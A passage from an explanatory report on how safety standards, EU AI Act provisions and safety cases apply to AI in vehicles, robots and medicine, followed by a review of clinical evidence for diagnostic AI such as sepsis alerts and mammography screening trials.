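*The trustworthiness of test environments*, by ASAM, an association that develops standards for automotive testing, explains that ISO 26262 already requires makers to qualify the tools they use to check safety-critical decisions. Makers must specify how they will use each tool and show that it complies. ISO 34502, the ISO standard on scenario-based testing, includes an annex on qualifying virtual test platforms, but the annex is for information only (ISO, 2022).

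ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), or ISO/PAS 34506, is the first international standard devoted to the subject. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO published it on 7 October 2026, and the University of Warwick and Transport Canada, which co-led the work, presented it in November. It covers virtual test environments, meaning the simulator together with the models and data it uses, in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. An earlier ISO outline mentions tests of software alone and tests that connect real hardware or a whole vehicle to a simulation.

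According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the qualification covers how well the simulation environment performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. For the imaginary shuttle, the performance check might compare simulated stops with real ones. The development check might examine how the simulator's makers test and record each change. The usage check might establish whether the shuttle's testers stick to the kinds of scenario for which they have real comparisons. This matters because a simulator that reproduces dry roads well may reproduce ice poorly.

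A successful qualification would give an authority reason to trust the simulator's results for the uses examined. It would not show that the shuttle is safe, because ISO/PAS 34506 does not cover the driving system's performance, and a qualified simulator can show the shuttle failing its tests. The document also does not cover the assessment of individual models, such as those of a sensor or the vehicle's motion, so the maker needs separate evidence for them. Errors in two models can cancel out. For example, if the simulated camera detects pedestrians too late and the simulated brakes are too strong, the stopping distance may look right in the comparison but be wrong at another speed.

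Makers can use the qualification to support an application for type approval under UN Regulation No. 185, the new international rules for automated driving, but they must still meet the regulation's requirements. Daniel Quirke of the self-driving company Wayve, which contributed to the document, welcomed it and said he hoped it would develop to cover the latest simulation methods.

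## What do standards ask a developer to show?

ISO/PAS 34506 covers one tool that a carmaker uses. Standards that cover the whole process of building a safe system tend to have broader requirements. Some require the developer to follow a process suited to the risk, some to measure performance and declare the result, and some to argue in writing that the system is safe. A single product may have to meet all three requirements.

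### A process to match the risk

IEC 61508, the general standard on electronic control systems, covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protective system working correctly. One example is a relay that cuts a motor's power when someone opens a guard. Engineers first work out how much risk the device has to remove, and this determines its safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a device in continuous use, SIL 1 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 allows less than one in 100 million hours.

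Relays break at random, and their makers keep records of how often, so engineers can calculate a failure rate. Suppose a relay fails dangerously once in a million hours, and an automatic self-test catches 99 percent of those failures in time. The rate of dangerous failures that get past the self-test is

10⁻⁶ × (1 − 0.99) = 10⁻⁸ per hour

or one in 100 million hours, which is just short of SIL 4. The standard has other conditions too, such as backup channels.

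Software doesn't wear out. A bug is present in every copy from the first day, and nobody has a table of how often programmers make a particular mistake. IEC 61508 therefore requires stricter working practices, such as more thorough reviews and tests, at higher safety integrity levels (SILs), so a SIL 4 label on software mainly describes how people developed it.

ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. Engineers score each hazard for severity (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (up to 4) and how hard it would be for people to avoid that harm (up to 3). The standard uses a table to set the safety level, but adding the scores gives the same result. A total of 10 gives the strictest level, ASIL D, and 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. A total below 7 requires only ordinary quality management.

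Suppose a fault could cause a fatal crash in everyday traffic. If almost any driver could prevent the crash by braking, the score is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or ASIL B. If the car has no driver and nobody else can intervene, the same fault scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or ASIL D, the strictest category.

### Why these methods miss learned mistakes

At ASIL D, ISO 26262 highly recommends a strict measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the code. For example, if a program opens a bus's doors only when the bus has stopped and the driver has pressed a button, meeting this measure requires tests that show each condition can change the decision by itself. This is a good way to find bugs in handwritten code, because a branch that no test has reached can contain an undetected mistake.

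A neural network's code is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds numbers, so one photograph may run nearly every line of it. Two networks of the same design run identical code, even if one was trained on correctly labelled pictures and the other on pictures where half the pedestrians were labelled "lamp post". The same tests therefore give both the same coverage score. The second network's mistake is in its millions of learned numbers, and a reviewer can't find it by reading them.

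The methods for hardware faults don't help either. When a network fails to detect a pedestrian in an unusual coat, every part of the computer may be working correctly, so a self-test finds nothing. A second computer running a copy of the network would miss the same pedestrian.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives little guidance on what a developer should show for an AI system. Its tables of software techniques list "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2 and above, but that entry covers software that corrects faults during operation and gives no method for judging a neural network that detects people.

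The older standards still matter for products that contain AI, because a memory fault can corrupt a well-trained network, and a fallback system is useless if its power supply fails at the same time as the main system. Following IEC 61508 or ISO 26262 yields good evidence about such faults, but hardly any about whether the network will recognise its surroundings in a new city.

### Process standards written for AI

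ISO and IEC began to fill this gap with ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI published in January 2024. It contains guidance but no requirements. The report classifies AI partly by its role, as shown in the table with invented examples.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | It is part of a safety function during operation | A camera network stops a robot when someone comes near |
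| B | Engineers use it to develop a safety function | A program helps to write the robot's stopping software |
| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it | A planner sends the robot close to people more often, so it has to stop more often |
| D | It is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A program on a separate computer counts finished parts |

Levels A and B each have two versions, depending on whether the AI can make decisions automatically.

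The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. They can't fully do this for Class II, but they can identify the properties the system needs and find methods to achieve them. Class III covers technology for which no adequate set of methods is known. A small decision tree that an engineer can read line by line might be Class I. A neural network that processes camera images is Class II at best, because the methods for showing that it is robust, such as those in the ISO/IEC 24029 series, have the gaps described earlier.

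A robot maker can sometimes avoid the problem by moving the AI from level A to level C. The network plans the robot's movements, and a conventional scanner stops the robot whenever anything enters a marked area. The safety evidence then rests mainly on the scanner, which engineers can assess with established methods. This works less well for a car, which can't stop for every object near it.

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is the successor to TR 5469. Its documents are technical specifications, so they can contain requirements that a developer could be held to. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, showed the whole series as still under development in July 2026.

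ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety-related AI in road vehicles. It works alongside ISO 26262 and with ISO 21448, which deals with dangers that arise without a fault. The developer starts with what the vehicle must do safely and derives requirements for the AI component and its data. The developer then looks for the causes of errors, tests the component, argues that the remaining risk is acceptable and plans how to monitor the component in use.

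Suppose a shuttle bus must detect a child 40 metres away at dusk. The data then need to include enough children at that distance in that light. If the team finds that all its dusk pictures were taken in summer, it knows before training that they don't show children in winter coats. Checking the data against the requirement gives much better evidence about live use than a code coverage score, because it connects conditions on the street to what the network learned from. But ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the developer to decide how many pictures are enough and how many missed children are too many.

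### Measure and declare

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act puts more weight on results. It requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness without giving a number, but other parts of the Act narrow down what a provider has to do. Article 8 refers to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 requires tests against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider chose beforehand. Article 10 requires data that take account of the system's intended setting, including its geography and how people behave there.

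The instructions for use have to include more than an accuracy figure. Under Article 13 they must also cover the level of robustness the provider tested for, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect performance. For the imagined scanner, a useful entry might read like this:

- The software found 282 of 300 tumours of at least 10 mm, or 94 percent.
- The patients were adults aged 40 to 80 at two hospitals with the same make of scanner.
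- The figure fell to 86 percent when patients moved during the scan.
- The provider has not tested the software on children.

A hospital with another make of scanner would know from this that the 94 percent might not apply, and could run its own test before buying. An accuracy figure alone could mislead the hospital. In a screening programme where 1 percent of people have a tumour, software that clears everybody is 99 percent accurate but finds no tumours.

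The provider still chooses the measure and the test patients, although the term "state of the art" makes weak products somewhat harder to justify. If competing products miss 4 percent of tumours, a provider whose software misses 15 percent will find it hard to call that appropriate. But if every product on the market is poor, matching them won't protect patients.

Article 15 describes robustness in looser terms than accuracy. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings. Backup systems are one way to achieve this. The Article also addresses systems that keep learning after release, because their own mistakes can become training data. If radiologists overlook a kind of tumour because they rely on the scanner's marks, and the software then learns from their reports, those reports will reinforce its mistake.

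### The missing European standards

A harmonised standard could define "appropriate" more precisely. In May 2023, the European Commission requested standards on high-risk AI, due by April 2025. CEN and Cenelec missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026.

CEN and CENELEC then changed their procedure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. If a draft passes the public enquiry, the two bodies skip the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

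EN 18286, the only standard completed so far, follows the structure of Article 17 of the Act. BSI (2026) contrasts EN 18286 with ISO 9001, the widely used but more general standard on quality management. Article 17 requires procedures for designing, verifying and validating each AI system, so an auditor can confirm that a scanner maker has a test procedure and follows it.

The planned standard on accuracy and robustness has been split into two parts. In 2025, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, listed both subjects under Part 2 of prEN 18229. A newer DIN page keeps that title, but its summary describes a document about transparency, and Portail Qualité lists Part 2 as "Transparency". Accuracy is now Part 4 and robustness is Part 5, and DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both.

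StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says that Part 4 will contain requirements and guidance on accuracy for AI in any sector. A document that broad is unlikely to set a miss rate for tumours, but it could still be useful if it required providers to report uncertainty, describe their test populations and give separate results for important groups. Another draft on the Luxembourg list, prEN 18281, covers methods for evaluating computer vision and may be closer to what a scanner maker needs.

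The delay affects who checks a product. For some products, EU law lets the maker avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July, allows this for products that contain high-risk AI only if the maker has followed harmonised standards, or specifications issued by the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for the system itself. These makers can't use the option until such standards or specifications exist for accuracy and robustness.

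### Where Article 15 applies directly

The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring staff, and from August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Of the three cases in this report, Article 15 applies directly only to diagnostic medicine. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. The law on medical devices is in Section A, so device makers must follow both that law and the Act. The laws on vehicles are in Section B, where Article 15 does not apply directly, but EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules for vehicles.

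Machinery, which includes factory robots, was in Section A until the July amendment moved it to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards on AI, a robot maker can follow the AI Act's harmonised standards and be presumed to meet the new requirements. A future standard on accuracy could therefore matter to robot makers even though Article 15 no longer covers robots directly.

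Medical device law nearly moved to Section B too. The European Parliament wanted to move every product law there, but a note from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, recorded no support among them for such a "radical change". MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, saw a single set of rules as simpler. The industry may still get something similar, because a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains. Governments were still working on the proposal in June, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026).

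Even without that reform, the Commission must decide by August 2027 where device law already protects people as well as the AI Act does. It can then limit how parts of the Act, including Article 15, apply to those products.

Products already on sale before August 2028 are also exempt from the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. If the maker of the imagined scanner lawfully sells one unit before then, it can keep selling the same model afterwards. Hospitals could be buying such scanners well into the 2030s. It is unclear whether retraining the software on new scans would count as a significant change, but experiments by D'Amour and colleagues suggest that it can alter how the software behaves on unfamiliar equipment.

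### Making the argument explicit

A safety case sets out the written argument that a system is safe in a particular place. With only a process certificate and an accuracy figure, readers have to work out for themselves whether it is. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Railways, nuclear power and defence also use them.

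Engineers usually arrange a safety case as a tree. The top is a claim about the system. An argument breaks that claim into smaller ones, and evidence supports each smaller claim. Here is a small example for the scanner.

- Claim: at this hospital, the software misses no more than 5 percent of lung tumours of at least 10 mm in adults.
- Argument: the software met this limit in a test, the test patients were like the hospital's, and the hospital uses the software as the testers did.
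  - Claim A: the software's miss rate in the test population is below 5 percent. Evidence: it missed 8 tumours out of 300, each from a different patient.
  - Claim B: the test patients were like the hospital's patients. Evidence: a comparison of ages, tumour sizes and makes of scanner with the hospital's records for the past year.
  - Claim C: the hospital uses the software in the same way. Evidence: a check of the installed version and a trial with the hospital's own staff.

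The evidence for claim A is fairly strong, because software with a true miss rate of 5 percent would miss 8 or fewer out of 300 only about 3 percent of the time. Most of the doubt probably concerns claims B and C, which an accuracy figure alone does not cover. If the hospital buys a different make of scanner, anyone reading the tree can see that claim B needs new evidence.

Writing the tree also shows how doubts accumulate. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent sure of each of the three smaller claims. If her doubts about them are independent, the chance that all three hold is

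0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

In the worst case, where no two doubts overlap, it is 85 percent. A real safety case can have hundreds of claims, so an argument that looks solid at every step may support its conclusion weakly.

### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. It was first published in 2020, and its main author is Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. The standard provides long lists of topics for the safety case to address and of common mistakes. It also specifies which topics developers may leave out and when they must justify leaving them out. It does not set a crash rate or a number of test miles.

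For a self-driving shuttle, such a list might prompt the developer to consider passengers who fall during hard braking, or a road worker who directs traffic by hand. The developer can't later claim to have forgotten a listed topic. The developer must also choose measurements that would show, after release, if a claim in the safety case is false. If the safety case depends on the shuttle detecting pedestrians at 40 metres, the developer could record how often it first detects one at only 20 metres.

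UL 4600 covers the whole product, but a developer also needs a way to argue about a learned component inside it. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York provided one in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). The method has six stages, each with a template for part of the safety case:

1. Describe what the component does in the whole system and which safety requirements depend on it.
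2. Turn those requirements into ones for the model, such as the largest share of pedestrians it may miss at 40 metres.
3. Specify and collect the data, and show that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made along the way.
5. Verify the model on data that the people who trained it have not seen.
6. Put the model into the system and test it there.

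If the training team can't see the verification data, it can't adjust the model to suit the final test, even unintentionally. Testing the model with its live camera also matters, because the model can pass on stored pictures and then receive blurred ones when the camera shakes.

The requirement for "complete" data in the third stage is the weak point of AMLAS, because nobody can list everything a car will encounter. AMLAS does require the developer to explain why the data are complete enough, which at least gives an assessor a specific argument to challenge.

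### The danger of arguing for your own product

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warns that the way people produce safety cases can lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe.

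She used a British military aircraft, the Nimrod, as an example. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before, but more than 40 percent of the hazards in it were still marked "open". Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the dangers it should have found. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

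UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, but an independent assessor can still fail to check the developer's work. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it had not read BAE's reports properly or questioned the results. An assessor needs the time, expertise and incentive to disagree with the developer, and depending on the developer for its next contract weakens that incentive.

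*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, sets out a method that requires developers to record doubts, known as defeaters, in the same document as their claims. Developers must then answer each doubt with evidence, change the system, or openly accept the doubt as a remaining risk.

The scanner's safety case can be challenged on its count of 300 tumours. If doctors confirmed a tumour only when a radiologist or the software had flagged it, the count leaves out any tumour that both missed, and the true miss rate could be well above 5 percent. The developer could address this doubt by checking which patients were diagnosed with cancer over the next two years.

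Assurance 2.0 also makes developers ask how likely they would be to see the same evidence if the claim were false. Bayes' theorem gives the effect:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose the developer reports that a pilot hospital made no complaints. The chance of no complaints might be 95 percent if the software is good and 90 percent if it is bad, since doctors seldom find out about a tumour that both they and the software missed. Someone who started out 50 percent sure that the software is good should now be about 51 percent sure. A blind check by outside radiologists might have a 90 percent chance of a good result if the software is good and a 10 percent chance if it is bad, so a good result would raise that person's confidence from 50 to 90 percent. A biased developer may be tempted to present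 both in the file as equally convincing.

The numbers in such calculations usually come from somebody's judgement, and methods that combine them across a whole safety case have a poor record. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined a dozen proposed methods and found examples where each could give implausible results, such as high confidence despite a serious gap in the evidence. It seems sensible to use the calculations to compare pieces of evidence, and to distrust a single confidence score for a whole system.

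There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Industries that adopted them usually changed their inspections, equipment and laws at about the same time, so the effect of the safety case itself is hard to isolate. The Nimrod case shows that a bad safety case can give false comfort, but so can an accuracy score or a process certificate. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, writing them with the people who operate the equipment, and calling them "risk cases" to remind their authors to look for risks.

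### Who should set the pass mark?

All of these requirements leave the developer to decide how many missed tumours or injured pedestrians are acceptable. People disagree about who should decide instead.

Standards committees have the strongest claim to technical knowledge. They have set numerical limits for decades, including the failure rates for each safety integrity level (SIL), and they can revise a document without legislation. But those limits cover dangerous failures of a device with a defined job, and engineers had plenty of data on relays and chips. Committees have much less experience with neural networks that read medical scans.

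Standards committees also have a problem with legitimacy. A company whose software misses 8 percent of tumours has little reason to agree to a limit of 5 percent, and patients seldom have the time or money to attend years of meetings. According to the European Ombudsman's summary of the complaint that led to the EU inquiry into AI standards, the public could not see who sat on the committee or read its minutes, and the complainant believed that big technology companies dominated it. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration by the Commission, according to the case details published with a reply from the European Commission (2026), but still asked for more openness.

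The European Commission reviews each of the committees' standards against the AI Act before giving it legal effect, according to its *General FAQ*. It can reject a weak standard, but because the Act gives no number to compare against, the Commission can't easily establish that a number in a standard is too lenient.

A regulator could set the limit itself. It can see confidential test results from competing makers, which no single company can. It can also choose different limits for lung scans and skin photographs, and tighten them as products improve. Article 41 of the AI Act gives the Commission a version of this power by letting it issue "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate. The main difficulty is expertise, since a small authority may depend on the industry for data and staff. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because national authorities were not ready.

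The case for having legislators decide how much harm is acceptable is that this is a choice between harms rather than a technical fact. A stricter limit on missed tumours usually means more false alarms, so more healthy people have unnecessary biopsies. A stricter limit for self-driving cars may keep them off the road for years while human drivers continue to kill people. Engineers can estimate these effects but have no special authority to choose between them, whereas voters can remove a politician who chooses badly. Parliaments already set similar limits, such as the blood alcohol limit for drivers. But parliaments legislate slowly, and a legal limit set for the software of 2026 could be far too lenient by 2030.

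It would probably be best for legislators to choose what a system must be at least as safe as, for regulators to turn that into limits for particular products, and for committees to specify how to measure the result. Article 15 leaves out the first step, so regulators and committees have no agreed level of safety to work from.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, because the average includes crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. To turn this benchmark into a number, somebody will have to decide which drivers count as careful and competent, then find out how often they crash.

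## What has been shown for AI in diagnostic medicine?

Medical researchers judge a study partly by how closely it resembles ordinary care. The table lists four kinds of study that diagnostic software can go through, starting with the one furthest from live use.

| Study | What researchers do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Run the software on stored scans with known answers | Whether it works on other hospitals' scans |
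| External validation | Do the same with scans from a place or period that supplied no training data | How it fits into a working clinic |
| Prospective study | Run it on new patients as they arrive | Whether patients would have done as well without it |
| Randomised trial | Assign patients by chance to care with or without the software | Whether the result holds elsewhere |

### Tests on stored scans

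Retrospective tests are cheap and can cover many patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography software on stored breast X-rays of 115,973 women from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The software found 54.1 percent of cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader at the original screening. It correctly cleared 94.3 percent of women without cancer, compared with 95.2 percent for the human reader.

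Both sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of screening, including some that may not have been visible at the screening itself. When they counted only cancers found at that screening, the same software's sensitivity was 91.3 percent. A hospital comparing two products would need to check which cancers each maker counted.

A good score on stored scans can also come from a shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two US hospitals, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and kept images from a network of hospitals in Indiana for external testing. The three sources supplied 158,323 images in total.

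The table gives each network's AUC, the chance that the network scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Training images | New patients, same source | Patients elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

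The 0.931 is misleading. Pneumonia appeared in 34 percent of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2 percent of NIH's, so a program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would score 0.861. A network can easily learn to tell the hospitals apart. One that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9 percent of the time for both, helped by clues such as the left and right markers on X-rays. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the jointly trained network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

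To confirm the cause, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the two training hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one training hospital as at the other, the network's score rose at those hospitals but not in Indiana.

The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the scores on them are imprecise. The two networks trained at a single hospital did not do clearly worse on those images. But the experiment shows why adding a second hospital to the training data can raise a test score without making the software better at finding disease.

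Later results for chest X-rays have varied. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, a commercial product reached an AUC of 0.923 on 948 emergency patients, but it wrongly flagged about a third of those without signs of pneumonia. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) found in *Impact of retraining and data partitions* that the AUC of a Covid-19 detection model fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, whose data were collected over a longer period. A hospital may therefore need external validation on its own later patients.

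### A sepsis alarm already in use

External validation sometimes comes only after hospitals have installed the software. Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged 18 percent of hospital stays but missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of this version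 produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. The model could therefore gain accuracy from the doctor's judgement, much as the skin cancer network did from surgical ink, but its alarms would then come too late to be much use.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, better than the first version's 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only warnings that came before doctors had acted on a suspicion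 of sepsis.

But the same score meant different things in different places. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the Michigan hospital had to set the alarm at a score of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. At Emory's setting, Michigan would have caught fewer. Even with each site's own setting, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that developed within the next 12 hours.

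Staff could see the alerts, which may also have affected the software's measured performance. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and an alert could prompt a doctor to place those orders. They think the effect was probably small, since recorded sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived. They did not measure whether fewer patients died.

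In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### From stored images to working clinics

Researchers can run software silently on new patients, showing no one the output, so that it doesn't influence doctors. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues did this with Google's mammography software at 12 London sites, after it had done well on the stored images. They had used images from about 2016 to choose its threshold for recalling a woman, and the silent run started in late 2023.

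In about the first two weeks, the software would have recalled 11.3 percent of women at one screening service and 12.3 percent at the other. The first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 percent. The software still ranked women by risk about as well as before, but the old threshold no longer suited its scores. A newer model of X-ray machine was probably part of the reason. In the stored images, the software had recalled 10.9 percent of women imaged on that model and 6.3 percent of those imaged on its predecessor from the same manufacturer.

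After the researchers raised the threshold, the recall rates dropped to 6.7 and 10 percent. They had aimed for rates no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's, but at the second service the software's rate was still more than five points above. The run was silent, so it affected no patients. It included only 73 cancers found at screening, too few to measure sensitivity well.

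A silent run also can't show how software changes people's work. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that were using Google software to look for diabetic eye disease. The nurses often photographed patients' eyes in rooms they could not make dark enough. The software rejected 21 percent of 1,838 photographs for low quality. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also delayed the queue.

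An earlier retrospective test, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, could not have revealed this problem because it used only images that were good enough to grade. The 25,326 images came from Thailand's national screening programme.

Refusing to read a bad photograph is safer than guessing, but the software can't find disease in the photographs it rejects. If a program rejects 21 percent of photographs and finds 90 percent of the disease in the rest, it finds only about 71 percent of all disease, assuming disease is equally common in both groups, and the clinic has to find the remainder another way.

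The Thai programme later did much better. In a prospective study by Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), the software found 91.4 percent of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8 percent for specialists who reviewed the images. Its specificity was almost the same as theirs. Singapore now uses a different system, SELENA+, in its national screening, according to Retinal Physician. The failures Beede and colleagues described were largely due to problems with lighting, equipment and workflow, which a health service can fix once it knows about them.

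### The Swedish randomised trial

A prospective study without random assignment can overstate or understate how well software performs. In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 463,094 women at 12 sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not, and they recalled slightly fewer women when using it. But the radiologists chose when to use AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for.

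The MASAI trial in Sweden avoided this by randomly assigning 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results.

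| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis found that AI reduced the number of readings by 44 percent, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

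The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. These are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers had planned the trial to answer the easier question of whether they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent. They could, because the upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18 percent increase. This is good evidence that a hospital can save radiologists a lot of time without a large rise in interval cancers, but much weaker evidence that interval cancers become rarer. A trial would need well over half a million women in each group to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a 12 percent reduction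 at these rates.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but AI did not necessarily prevent a similar share of interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer between screenings. Even if the number of interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity would have risen to 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding tumours of a kind that, in the control group, had probably not come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help to show how many would have. The trial has not yet shown an effect on deaths.

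### Another country, scanner or version

MASAI tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so its result applies to that combination. Sweden recalls few women, about 2 percent in the trial's interim results, compared with almost 4 percent in the German study. A programme that recalls more women starts with a different balance between missed cancers and false alarms.

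The closest thing to a replication in 2026 came from Spain. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports on a prospective study of 31,301 women that went further than MASAI, because no radiologist looked at the mammograms that the AI classed as low-risk. According to the French cancer institute (Institut national du cancer, 2026), radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 percent and the detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but recalls rose by 14.8 percent, which was too much to pass the study's own test. Detection and recalls both rose with ordinary digital mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast, neither changed much.

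The Spanish and German studies support the finding that AI helps to detect more cancers. They do not settle whether false alarms stay constant, and neither was a randomised repeat of MASAI. A larger trial, EDITH, has begun in England and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). British women wait three years between screenings, so the researchers will have more interval cancers to count.

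A change of scanner can matter as much as a change of country. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI system on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme, taken on three makes of machine. With the same threshold for all three, the system had a sensitivity of 90.5 percent on Siemens and GE machines, but 65.7 percent on the Philips one. Reporting only the overall sensitivity, 83.8 percent, would have concealed this difference.

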